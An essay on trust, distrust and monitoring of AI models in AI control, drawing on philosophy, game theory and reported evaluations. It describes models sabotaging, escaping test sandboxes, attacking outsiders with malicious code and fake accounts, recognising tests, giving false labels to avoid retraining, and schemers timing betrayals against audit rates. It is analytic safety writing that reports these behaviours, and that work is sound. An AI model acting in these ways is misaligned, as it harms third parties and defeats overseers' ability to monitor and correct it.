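Most philosophers who have written about distrust think it is more than a lack of trust. Edna Ullmann-Margalit wrote that a person can be "suspended between" trust and distrust, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. In *Trust and Distrust*, Jason D'Cruz says he doesn't trust his colleagues with financial planning, but only because he has no idea whether they would be good at it.

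Paul Faulkner disagrees, arguing that if we have always taken someone's good behaviour for granted and can no longer do so, we are left with distrust. D'Cruz answers that this shows only what happens when people *lose* trust. If so, Faulkner's argument does not apply to overseers who have never trusted a new model.

D'Cruz also describes how we can stop trusting someone without starting to distrust them. Suppose you admire a woman's long record of reliability, then learn that she never had a feasible alternative. Her record no longer gives you a reason to trust her, but you have no reason to think badly of her either. Overseers are in much the same position with a capable model that has always behaved well, because a scheming model would have behaved well too.

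Overseers would go too far if they took a model's good record as a sign of cunning. Trudy Govier, whom D'Cruz quotes, observed that once we distrust people, we tend to interpret even their good behaviour as misleading. Such distrust can survive any evidence, whereas overseers who merely haven't ruled out scheming can say what evidence would change their minds.

People who neither trust nor distrust someone may still have to decide what to do. In *As if trust*, MacKenzie and Moore (2024) imagine a man in rainy northern England with a leaking roof. The only roofer he has found gets mixed reviews and wants part of the payment in advance. The man doesn't actively distrust the roofer but has few reasons to trust him.

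Ullmann-Margalit thought that such cases call for a presumption, a default that we keep until we have reason to drop it. Control researchers in effect presume distrust when they plan for safety, since they treat a capable model as a possible schemer until someone shows otherwise. Ullmann-Margalit doubted that distrust was the right default between people. That default is easier to defend for AI models, because it guides only the precautions. Overseers can plan as if a model will attack without believing that it will, just as someone can rely on a footbridge without believing that it will hold.

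### What distrust requires

On Hawley's commitment account, I distrust you to do something if I think you are committed to doing it but don't rely on you to do it. Hawley doesn't rely on her colleagues to buy her champagne next Friday, but it would be offensive to say she distrusts them to do so, since they never said they would. If they surprised her with a bottle, she wouldn't owe them an apology, as she would if she had wrongly distrusted them.

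This definition is too broad. In an example from *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust*, Alice promises to water Ethel's plants while Ethel is on holiday. Ethel then asks Alistair to do it instead, because he is having a hard time and needs a reason to leave the house. Ethel doesn't distrust Alice, even though she isn't relying on her promise. Tallant therefore adds that the lack of reliance must come from reservations about whether the person can be relied on.

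D'Cruz describes a case that this addition does not solve. A financier buys insurance that pays out when borrowers default on their loans. He believes the borrowers are committed to repaying, but strongly doubts that they will. Yet he doesn't seem to distrust them, because he hopes they will default. D'Cruz suggests that distrust is a defensive stance towards someone we see as a threat. In his definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, people who distrust someone tend to avoid relying on them or being vulnerable to them in situations where they have expectations about how the person *ought* to behave. They do so because they see the person as malevolent, incompetent or lacking integrity.

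On Hawley's account, whether overseers distrust an untrusted model depends on whether the model can have commitments. If it can't, neither trust nor distrust is appropriate. Hawley illustrates this with two armed strangers who meet in a Wild West desert where everyone knows there are no rules. Each may try to predict whether the other will shoot, and would be wise to take precautions. But neither has committed to sparing the other, so a stranger who shoots is vicious but not untrustworthy.

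If a model *can* be committed to not sabotaging its work, Hawley's account implies that the overseers distrust it, because they believe it has this commitment and don't rely on it to keep it. Tallant's addition doesn't change this, because the overseers do have reservations. But it seems wrong to say that they distrust the model when they have no evidence against it. A bank clerk who asks a new customer for identification isn't relying on her to be who she says she is, and has reservations about strangers in general, but the customer would be mistaken to conclude that the clerk distrusts her.

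D'Cruz's definition explains why. Like the clerk, overseers of an untrusted model take precautions without seeing it as malevolent or lacking integrity. They behave in some ways like people who distrust the model, but they have formed no opinion of its character, whereas distrust involves a low one.

If the overseers caught the model hiding what it had done, they might come to distrust it in D'Cruz's sense, or in whatever similar sense applies to machines. Control researchers would call the model untrusted both before and after the discovery, although the overseers' reasons for caution would be very different. They might reasonably let the model work under supervision before the discovery, but afterwards they might do better to stop using it until they understood what had happened.

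### Whether monitoring displaces trust

Even if checking a model doesn't amount to distrust, it might still be incompatible with trust. Baier called trust "a fragile plant" that may not survive an inspection of its roots. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who trusts a friend to drive straight home after work, but then secretly follows the friend the whole way to make sure. The trust seems to be gone by the time they arrive. The economist Partha Dasgupta similarly thought that trust matters *before* we can monitor what others do.

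Some precautions don't reduce trust. Parents who trust a teenager with the car can buy extra insurance without trusting the teenager any less. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains this by distinguishing between reducing the risk of betrayal and limiting the harm if it happens. Following the car is an attempt to reduce the risk, while insurance pays for the damage and leaves the teenager as free as before.

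By this distinction, a company that keeps nightly backups in case an AI agent deletes its records doesn't necessarily trust the agent any less. A monitor that reads each command is harder to classify. It makes the agent less likely to attempt something harmful only if the agent knows about the monitor and is deterred. But it can stop an attempt from succeeding, which neither insurance nor a backup can do.

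*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something important to the trusting party, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". On this definition, a manager who could check an employee's work at any time may still trust the employee.

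However, Mayer and colleagues do not count all cooperation as trust. They describe an employee who cooperates with a colleague she doesn't trust, because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for harming her. She may appear to trust the colleague, but she sees little risk in cooperating and might stop if the manager left.

Their definition suggests a practical test of whether overseers trust a model. If the monitor breaks down for an hour and the overseers let the model carry on with the same work, they are willing to be vulnerable to it, and the checks were an extra precaution. If they pause the model until the monitor works again, they had been counting on the checks. Control researchers would normally pause an untrusted model, at least if it was doing anything dangerous, so on this definition they do not trust it. Monitoring the model would not by itself show this, because overseers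 might also monitor a model they trust.

Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust and control*, go further and argue that checking can add to trust. They accept that control is opposed to trust in the strict sense of trust in another agent's own willingness and competence. But they treat this strict trust as only one part of the overall trust we need before we rely on someone. When the agent's qualities aren't enough, control can make up the difference. For example, a customer might hire an unknown builder only because an inspector will look at the work before the final payment.

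They also argue that control can increase strict trust, because a person may become more willing or more effective when someone is checking. Control can also reduce it. A conscientious builder may take more care if a good inspector is coming, while another may leave the inspector to find the mistakes.

Castelfranchi and Falcone distinguish two kinds of control. One aims to prevent violations and mistakes, and the other aims to prevent damage once they have happened. A monitor that reads commands before they run is mainly the second kind, so overseers can value it even if they think being watched would not improve a model's behavior.

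Control also creates a need to trust the controller. A customer who hires an inspector depends on the inspector's honesty and skill. Overseers who use a weak monitor to check an untrusted model similarly depend on the monitor, and if they add a second monitor to check the first, they depend on that one too. At some point they have to stop adding checks and rely on something that nobody is currently checking.

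### When a check is worth its cost

A simple calculation shows why overseers might check a model that they think is almost certainly harmless. Let c be the cost of a check, d the chance that it catches a harmful act in time, and L the loss if the act goes through. If q is the chance that the act is harmful, checking is worthwhile when

q × d × L > c, or equivalently q > c / (d × L).

Suppose a check costs 1 and has a 0.8 chance of catching a harmful command that would cause a loss of 1,000. Checking is then worthwhile if q, the probability that the command is harmful, exceeds 1/800, or 0.125%. This threshold depends heavily on the size of the loss. Overseers who were 99.8% sure that a command was harmless should still check it, because the check would prevent an average loss of 1.6 and cost only 1.

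| Loss if a harmful act goes through | Checking pays if the chance of harm is above |
|---|---|
| 10 | 12.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.125% |
| 100,000 | 0.00125% |

(The calculation leaves out false alarms, and any effect that checking has on how the model behaves.)

This also helps explain why checking feels like distrust between people. A man who follows his friend home risks hurting her if she notices. Suppose he counts that hurt as a loss of 50 and the trip as a loss of 1, with the same loss from harm and the same chance of detection as before. The check now has a total downside of 51, so it is worthwhile only if he thinks there is more than a 6.4% chance that she will do something harmful. If she catches him, she can reasonably infer that he thinks quite badly of her. People can infer much less from a check that takes little effort and hurts nobody. Nurses count the instruments after every operation,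 and a surgeon who took this as an insult would misunderstand its purpose.

Most checks on AI models are of this routine kind. If a model can't take offence, its overseers have one less reason not to check it, and their decision to check it is little evidence of what they think of it. If future models turn out to have feelings that constant checking would hurt, overseers would have to weigh that hurt too. Checking would then be worthwhile only at a higher chance of harm from the model, but that chance could still be very low when the possible loss is very large.

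### The monitor that nobody questions

Overseers may check every command from the untrusted model but seldom check the commands that the weak monitor passes. Earlier accounts suggest that overseers merely rely on the monitor rather than trust it, because it has no goodwill for them to count on, probably has no commitments, and could not betray them.

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen offers an account on which they may trust it after all. He describes trust as an *unquestioning attitude*, in which we rely on something while setting aside whether it is reliable. We can take this attitude toward objects. A climber who trusts a rope doesn't keep wondering whether it will hold, and can give her full attention to the climb. She needn't think the rope wishes her well or has promised her anything.

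Nguyen's account of trust is closer than Baier's to what AI control means by "trusted". Overseers keep asking whether the untrusted model might be scheming, but they can stop asking this about the monitor once tests have convinced them that it is too weak to scheme. They then trust the monitor in Nguyen's sense, which does not require it to be like a person.

Someone can leave a monitor unchecked without having this attitude. One engineer might have stopped thinking about whether the monitor could scheme, while another might still worry about it but have no budget for further tests. Both rely on the monitor, but only the first trusts it in Nguyen's sense. The first engineer may still measure how many dangerous commands the monitor misses, since people can stop asking one question about something and keep asking others.

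An unquestioning attitude is useful because nobody can reconsider everything at once, but it can outlast the evidence for it. Overseers who regard a monitor's trustworthiness as settled may not think to test it again when someone gives it better tools. A climber can sensibly trust her rope if she inspects it before each climb and then stops thinking about it. Overseers could likewise schedule new tests, and also require them whenever anyone changes the monitor's set-up.

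### Trust as reduced monitoring

Perret, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, also connect trust with a lack of checking, but they define trust by behaviour. On their definition, an agent trusts a partner when it has seen enough cooperation to start checking less often. Both engineers in the earlier example would count as trusting the monitor if they had reduced their checks for this reason. Researchers can apply this definition to people or AI systems without knowing what is going on inside them.

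Their model is a game for two players that lasts 50 rounds on average. In each round, both players choose to cooperate or defect. They get 1 point each if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T points and the cooperator gets S. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, T is more than 1 and S is negative, so in any single round a player does better by defecting. Perret and colleagues also studied two milder games. In the *snowdrift* game, cooperating with a defector is better than defecting in return, and in the *stag hunt*, the best response to cooperation is to cooperate. In most runs, a player had to give up 0.25 points to find out what the other had done.

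They compared five strategies:

- *Always cooperate* and *always defect* never check.
- *Tit-for-tat* cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move, so it has to pay for a check every round.
- *Trust-based cooperation* begins as tit-for-tat. Once the partner has cooperated often enough (the threshold was three), it cooperates without looking in most rounds and checks at random in one round out of four. If it catches a defection, it goes back to tit-for-tat for the rest of the game.
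- *Trust-based defection* cooperates until that threshold and then defects in every round.

The strategies competed in a population of 100 players, who tended to copy those with higher scores. Perret and colleagues then calculated how much of the time each strategy would prevail in the long run.

In the prisoner's dilemma, trust-based cooperation was the most successful strategy when the cost of checking was moderate. When the cost was high, the most common strategy was to always defect, but adding the two trust-based strategies still increased cooperation at every cost tested. In the stag hunt, trust-based cooperation was fairly common but did little to increase cooperation unless players made mistakes. Players in that game could do well by always cooperating, without the cost of checking.

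Trust was more useful when players made mistakes. If two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects by accident, the other retaliates, and cooperation can break down for many rounds. A trusting player often doesn't notice the accident. In the prisoner's dilemma, the trust-based strategies increased cooperation the most when players made mistakes in about 2% to 3% of their moves.

Some evidence suggests that people behave in a similar way. Perret and colleagues cite an experiment with investors who had to pay to see how their partners had behaved before. The investors checked less when it cost them something and in later rounds.

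### What the model implies about scheming

Perret and colleagues compare trust-based defection to a scheming AI waiting for an auditor or developer to relax oversight. The cost of checking corresponds to the cost of auditing the AI. They suggest that using payoffs from AI control experiments in their model could help people design audits.

Trust probably survives, even though some players are out to exploit it, because a deceiver gives up a long and profitable relationship for a small gain. With a check in one round out of four, a deceiver defects about four times on average, including the time it is caught. Even at the highest value of T, which is 2, these defections earn only 8 points, while a pair of trusting cooperators would earn about 44 points each over the same 47 rounds.

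This changes when checks are rare. If the trusting player checks only one round in 25, the deceiver gets away with about 21 defections, worth up to 43 points. Two cooperators would earn about 46.5 each, so the deceiver can end up only slightly worse off. This may partly explain why Perret and colleagues found that such infrequent checking reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma but increased it in the two milder games.

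The comparison with AI control has limits. A betrayed player in the prisoner's dilemma loses at most 1 point in a round, so the four defections do little damage. The victim loses more, almost 11 points on average, to continued checks on a partner it already knows is defecting. An AI company could stop using a model it had caught, but by then it might have suffered a loss that no number of good rounds would make up for. When such a loss is possible, three cooperative moves are far too little evidence for relaxing the checks.

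The simulated players also check only after their partner has acted, which is like auditing a model's past work. A monitor that reads commands before they run can prevent the harm. Perret and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications. The threshold and the rate of checking are fixed, players can't regain lost trust, and more complex deceivers might do better than the one they studied.

Their model still suggests a rough rule for audits that come after the event. Suppose a deceiver gains G from each betrayal, and would gain V in total by continuing to cooperate. If overseers check a proportion p of its actions, it can expect to get away with about 1/p betrayals in a long game, so deceit is unprofitable when

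G / p < V, or equivalently p > G / V.

If a betrayal is worth a tenth of everything a deceptive model could gain by cooperating, the overseers need to check more than one action in ten to deter it. If a single betrayal is worth more than all of those gains, they would have to check more than 100% of actions, which is impossible. Even auditing every action would not deter such a model if the audits always came too late to stop the betrayal. The overseers would have to catch the act before it took effect, or have good reason to believe that the model would not attempt it.

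## What can support reliance on a model that is not weak

Overseers can rely on a weak model not to scheme without knowing its goals. But as models improve, each new generation contains fewer that overseers can show to be incapable of scheming. Although they can keep using an old model that they cleared years ago, the work it has to review keeps getting harder. The old model may still notice a command that deletes a folder of customer records, but it is less likely to notice that a redesigned login system, spread over hundreds of files, gives outsiders a way in.

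If weakness is the only evidence for trusting a monitor, there is a limit to how capable a trusted monitor can be. Better tests might raise that limit a little by showing that a somewhat stronger model still cannot scheme, and better instructions can help a weak monitor catch more. Neither helps for long if the untrusted models being monitored keep improving.

By April 2026, the weakness of Anthropic's best model could support only part of the argument for relying on it. In its risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that the model might be able to perform every task required for the kinds of harm the company was considering, given enough computing time, no monitoring, and the chance to fail and try again. Anthropic therefore stopped relying on most limits to the model's abilities. The only limit it still relied on was that the model was not good at acting covertly and reliably.

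*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has also found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Overseers who want to rely on such models need evidence about what the models are inclined to do.

### Track record

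A developer can start from its experience with earlier models. In the Mythos Preview update, Anthropic argued roughly as follows:

1. People had used earlier Claude models, including Opus 4.6, very widely.
2. Those models were not good enough at hiding to conceal a consistent misaligned goal through all that use.
3. If they had had such a goal, Anthropic would have expected to see warning signs, and it saw none.
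4. So Anthropic's way of developing models tends not to produce models with dangerous goals of this kind.
5. So a new model that Anthropic develops in a similar way probably lacks them too.

The second step is an inability argument. Opus 4.6's good record counts as evidence only because Opus 4.6 was bad at hiding its goals, so the case for relying on a successor that may not be weak depends on the weakness of an earlier model. A developer can't repeat this argument indefinitely, because once it has a model that could have hidden its goals, that model's clean record is little evidence about the next one.

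Anthropic gave the argument from experience with earlier models less weight than before, because the capability gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview was larger than those between previous releases. It had also tried to train misaligned models on purpose, and found that small changes to its usual training did not readily produce consistent or subtle misalignment. But it ran those experiments on Claude Sonnet 4 models, which were much less capable, so it had limited confidence that the result would carry over to Mythos Preview. Anthropic's August risk report still includes experience with earlier models as one of its claims.

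Overseers can also look at the model's own record. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for real work before its release, and Anthropic treated the monitored record of this use as its main protection against models that behave well only in tests. It had some reason to do so, because the most worrying behaviour of early versions turned up in complex internal work, not in Anthropic's evaluations. Such data is, as Anthropic says, "inherently immune" to the problem of models recognising tests, but a schemer doing real work could still behave well because it expects someone to be watching.

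Anthropic described Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model by a significant margin, but also as the one that probably posed the greatest misalignment risk. It compared the model to a seasoned mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but may put clients in greater danger because they hire the seasoned guide for harder climbs. If a new model takes harmful actions half as often per task as the old one, and its overseers respond by giving it ten times as many unsupervised tasks, they should expect five times as many harmful actions.

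### Behavioural tests

Instead of waiting for a track record, overseers can test a model in situations where it could gain from misbehaving. UK AISI calls this a significantly harder scientific problem than measuring what a model can do. A model shows that it can solve a hard problem by solving it, but good behaviour in a test doesn't show that it will behave well in other situations.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. They confirmed no case of sabotage. But two of the models, Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5, often refused to help with the research, and when they refused, the testers couldn't see whether they would have done the work honestly.

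Different tests can also give conflicting results. An outside partner gave an early version of Mythos Preview an AI research project that already contained small acts of sabotage. According to Anthropic, the model was more than twice as likely as Opus 4.6 to continue the sabotage, although it did better than Opus 4.6 on nearly everything else Anthropic measured.

If a model does badly, its developer can train it to do better, but it is then hard to tell what the training changed. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describes a study of this problem, conducted with OpenAI. The researchers taught two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to cite and apply written rules against covert and deceptive action. They trained the models on a narrow set of situations and then tested them on 26 evaluations that differed from the training. Nobody told the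 models to act covertly, but the situations made covert action useful.

| | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Covert actions before training | 13% | 8.7% |
| Covert actions after training | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Reasoning mentions being tested, before training | 2.3% | 0.9% |
| Reasoning mentions being tested, after training | 4.5% | 5.5% |

Covert actions fell to about a thirtieth of their earlier rate. But the models' reasoning also more often referred to being tested, and further experiments on o3 showed that such reasoning makes covert action less likely. Apollo Research concluded that recognition of tests might explain part of the improvement.

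The published figures put a rough limit on the size of that part, if we count only recognition that the models wrote down. Suppose the trained o3 would otherwise have acted covertly every time it mentioned a test. Recognition would then account for 4.5 points of its 12.6-point drop and, under the same assumption, 5.5 points of o4-mini's 8.4-point drop. This assumption is extreme, so most of o3's improvement, and probably most of o4-mini's, came from something else. It may have been a real change in the models' inclinations, or recognition that they didn't write down, which these figures cannot measure.

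The problem is likely to grow. In a separate OpenAI training run that aimed only at capabilities, the share of samples in which the model mentioned being tested rose from 2.0% to 20.6%. Apollo Research points out that training against scheming can either remove it or teach the model to hide it better, and that the two results look the same from outside.

The researchers also tried the method on a model they knew was misaligned. They trained o4-mini to have a hidden goal of sabotaging its successor, then gave it the anti-scheming training. This largely suppressed the goal, although testers who searched harder still found cases where the model broke the rules to pursue it. The result is encouraging, but the researchers did not try to make the model resist the training, as a real schemer might. The effect also wore off slightly after further training on skills such as coding. o4-mini's rate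 of covert action rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, and it began to treat the rules as slightly less binding.

### Recklessness and scheming in the incidents of 2026

In 2026, several developers and testers found that models had attacked real people and organisations during cybersecurity tests. These incidents are some of the best available evidence about the inclinations of highly capable models, because they show what the models did when they had a real opportunity to cause harm. However, the incidents are easy to misread as proof of scheming.

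Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. It also noted that OpenAI had reported a few days earlier that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, on how the incidents differed: OpenAI's agents found their own way out, Anthropic had connected its tests to the internet by accident, and the UK AI Security Institute had turned internet access on deliberately. Martin thought the cases shared a lack of monitoring.

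Anthropic later found a fourth incident and investigated what had gone wrong with the models. It had first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that their targets were part of a simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew this explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed.

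Its new diagnosis had two parts. The models showed *biased reasoning*, reading the evidence in ways that favoured carrying on, and *recklessness*, a readiness to keep pursuing the task even when this could do harm. The models differed a good deal:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. When researchers replayed the episode with added clues that nobody had authorised it, the model attacked much less often.
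- An unreleased research model stopped when it realised that its surroundings were real. In most replays, however, it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 went on attacking in replays with clearer signs that its surroundings were real, and stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported a separate case, in which Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real person's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) calls the incident serious, although it caused no real-world harm. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then recreated the situation in simulation. They added up to sixteen clarifications to the model's notes, stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in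 the test. With all sixteen, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task, but it continued the attack in every run. When the notes also included an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

The evidence suggests that this was not scheming as control researchers mostly define it, because these models were pursuing the task that people had given them. Anthropic found no goals beyond that task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to avoid oversight in its own four incidents. Järviniemi and colleagues likewise thought that Mythos 5's bias was probably aimed at completing its task, though they found this difficult to analyse.

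Some details fit this verdict less well. The fake accounts were plainly deceptive, though they were meant to deceive the maintainer and not the model's overseers. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. A model that gives different answers to different audiences is managing what people think of it, at least a little. OpenAI's agents had to get past a barrier meant to contain them, which takes more skill at working around restrictions, but it would be scheming only if the agents were also hiding an aim of their own.

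The bias complicates the distinction between honest and strategic failure. A monitor might read a dangerous command, find a poor reason to think it harmless, and pass it. This would not be a strategic failure in the full sense, because the monitor has not knowingly withheld a report. But it would not be a simple lack of skill either, since the same model might have judged the command correctly if nothing had depended on the answer. Anthropic found something similar when it showed individual pieces of the evidence to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies were much more likely than the original to read the pieces as signs of a real system. Such failures would count as honest in the formula for a monitor's total miss rate, but overseers could not expect them to occur at random.

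The incidents also show that a clean record can be weak grounds for relying on a model. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test transcripts in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, and found six runs (about 0.004%) with attacks on real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs (about 21%) in the UK institute's tests. These rates come from different models and tasks, so they can't be compared directly. Still, a long record may contain very few occasions on which a model had both a reason and an opportunity to do harm.

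Anthropic's pre-release audits also did not reveal misalignment this severe, partly because the company had never run a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

### Good results for different reasons

Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. Each model had a cybersecurity exercise to solve, a stated target, and opportunities to attack outsiders instead. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and looked at the reasons it wrote down when it did not.

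| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
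| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have perfect scores, but the scores support different conclusions. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it ran into difficulties, so its result is closer to that of the messenger who cannot read. A more skilled model with the same inclinations might well have gone further. The reason in Opus 5.5's output for holding back was the kind its overseers would hope for.

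Even that reason may be misleading. The newer Claude models were much more likely to suspect that the exercise was a test of their alignment than Mythos 5, which considered this in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they therefore can't confidently credit the improvement to better alignment. Conversely, GPT-6 Astra might have been more careful if it had thought the results of its actions were real, since it stated in 89% of its runs that they were fabricated.

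The gap between what models did and what they said is also a reason to be cautious about interviews. In the recreated incident, six of the seven models often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said that an attack would harm real people. For some of the six, the gap nearly disappeared when the researchers asked instead whether the maintainer was real. A model that can say why it should not attack but attacks anyway would not be trustworthy on Jones's later account, which requires it to act on such reasons.

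### Looking inside the model

In the Mythos Preview update, Anthropic said that its evidence came from several sources, often independent of each other. That independence makes the combined evidence much stronger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 10% chance of being a schemer, and that a schemer has a 50% chance of passing each of three checks that an honest model always passes. If the checks are independent, a model that passes all three has about a 1.4% chance of being a schemer. If a schemer that passes one check always passes the others, the chance is about 5.3%, the same as after a single check.

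The track record, the audits and the behavioural tests may fail together, because a schemer that is good at recognising what overseers are looking for could use that skill to pass all of them. Evidence from a model's internal activity might avoid this problem, because a model may have much less control over the calculations that produce its writing than over the writing itself.

Anthropic has already used this kind of evidence to check its tests. It suppressed the internal activity in Mythos Preview associated with recognising a test, then reran some behavioural evaluations. Some kinds of misbehaviour, such as cooperation with harmful instructions, became modestly more common, while the effect on deception and power-seeking was limited. These results are mildly reassuring, but Anthropic had no direct evidence that the method would reliably expose hidden misalignment, and it did not use the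 method in its most realistic tests.

In the investigation of the 2026 incidents, Anthropic's tools again produced only weak evidence. It suggested that some of what Mythos 5 wrote about being in a simulation was inconsistent with the model's internal state, or more confident than that state warranted. This was useful alongside the replays but would have been thin evidence on its own.

In December 2026, Lindsey wrote for Anthropic's interpretability team that it had turned from its long-term aim of fully explaining how models work to research that can help safety within about 6 to 18 months. A full explanation has proved difficult. Work on tools that translate internal activity into ordinary text has gone better, and Anthropic now builds monitors on them, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made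 a similar change a year earlier (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025).

An unreliable tool of this kind can still be a good alarm. If it detects signs of a plan to deceive, people can investigate, and they lose only some time if it was wrong. To conclude that a model has no such plan because the tool found none, they need to know how often the tool would miss a plan that was there. They have few models known to be scheming to test it on. Researchers can substitute models they have deliberately trained to be misaligned, but a goal that arose by accident might look different inside the model.

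Written reasoning has the same limitation, and the incidents weakened the case for relying on it. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning presented the actions as harmless. Other safeguards that act before or during the work would have caught it. AISI wrote in December that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

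### Trust for one task

Philosophers often describe trust as a three-place relation, in which A trusts B to do X. In AI control, X is always the same, because calling a model "trusted" means trusting it not to scheme in anything it does. Overseers who cannot establish something so broad might try to establish that they can trust the model to do something narrower.

According to one view put forward in 2026, a capable monitor that has passed thorough tests of its monitoring is a model that its overseers trust for that one task. A monitor's job is narrow and repetitive, so its overseers can make their tests resemble real use more closely than they could for an agent that does many kinds of work. They can also mix further tests into the monitor's ordinary work.

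Whether the narrower trust is justified depends on how the model might be misaligned. Anthropic distinguishes *coherent* misalignment, in which a model has much the same bad goals in most situations, from *context-dependent* misalignment, which appears only in some. If the misalignment is context-dependent, it makes sense to test the monitor on its own task, because a model that becomes reckless during long cybersecurity exercises may never do so while reading and scoring commands. Anthropic notes that a model that misbehaves only rarely can help supervise others, as long as its failures are independent of theirs.

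A coherent schemer, however, would try to pass tests of its monitoring in order to keep the job, just as it would any other test. Skill varies from one task to another, so we can sensibly trust a dentist with our teeth but not with our taxes. Malice carries over between tasks more easily than skill does. If we learned that the dentist was secretly trying to ruin us, we wouldn't trust them with our teeth either.

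Overseers also have to be precise enough about the task they trust a model to do. The Claude judges that Lynch and colleagues studied gave far more false labels when the labels would lead to training that the judges objected to. Someone who tested the same judges without mentioning any consequences could have concluded that they were trustworthy at labelling transcripts, but those tests would have supported trusting them only when nothing they cared about depended on the labels.

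*Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini et al., 2024) argues that users' trust is justified only if they have good evidence of both competence and alignment. For a monitor, competence roughly means a low rate of accidental misses, and alignment includes a low chance of deliberate ones. The inability argument can remove the need for evidence of alignment, but only if the monitor is weak.

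Manzini and colleagues also apply both conditions to the companies that develop the assistants, and look for evidence in company practices and outside governance as well as in the system's design. This suits capable models, because most evidence about them comes from their developers. Similarly, monika_j and Hobbhahn want the independent evaluators to work inside AI companies, and have announced a first pilot with OpenAI. Such evaluators could examine records and tools that outsiders never see, though they would judge largely the same kinds of evidence.

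### Extending autonomy as trust grows

In its constitution for Claude, which sets out how the model should behave and why, Anthropic treats trust as something that people can extend in stages. It aims to give Claude more autonomy as trust increases, and expects to widen the range of things that AIs may do on their own as evidence about their values and behaviour improves. It regards giving AIs irrevocable high-stakes power as a much further step, which calls for extreme caution.

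The constitution also says that, in the meantime, Claude should hold back from actions its overseers have not approved, even when it is confident that they would be good and may be right. People don't have Claude's evidence, and Anthropic wants Claude to be an AI that they can rightly trust on the evidence they do have. In the vocabulary of AI control, an aligned model that held back in this way would be accepting treatment as an untrusted model. This would make it easier for its overseers to be cautious, but it would be weak evidence that the model is aligned, since a schemer would also accept supervision for as long as that served its purposes.

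Extending a model's autonomy in stages is a sensible way to gather evidence if overseers can see the failures at each stage and recover from them. They might let a model merge small changes to a program without review, check a sample afterwards, and allow larger changes if the sample is clean. This method is weakest against a model that is waiting for a particular opportunity, because overseers could learn nothing from its earlier behaviour about what it would do when that opportunity arrived. They therefore have reason to keep the power to withdraw permissions, so that they can act if they find out they were wrong about the model.
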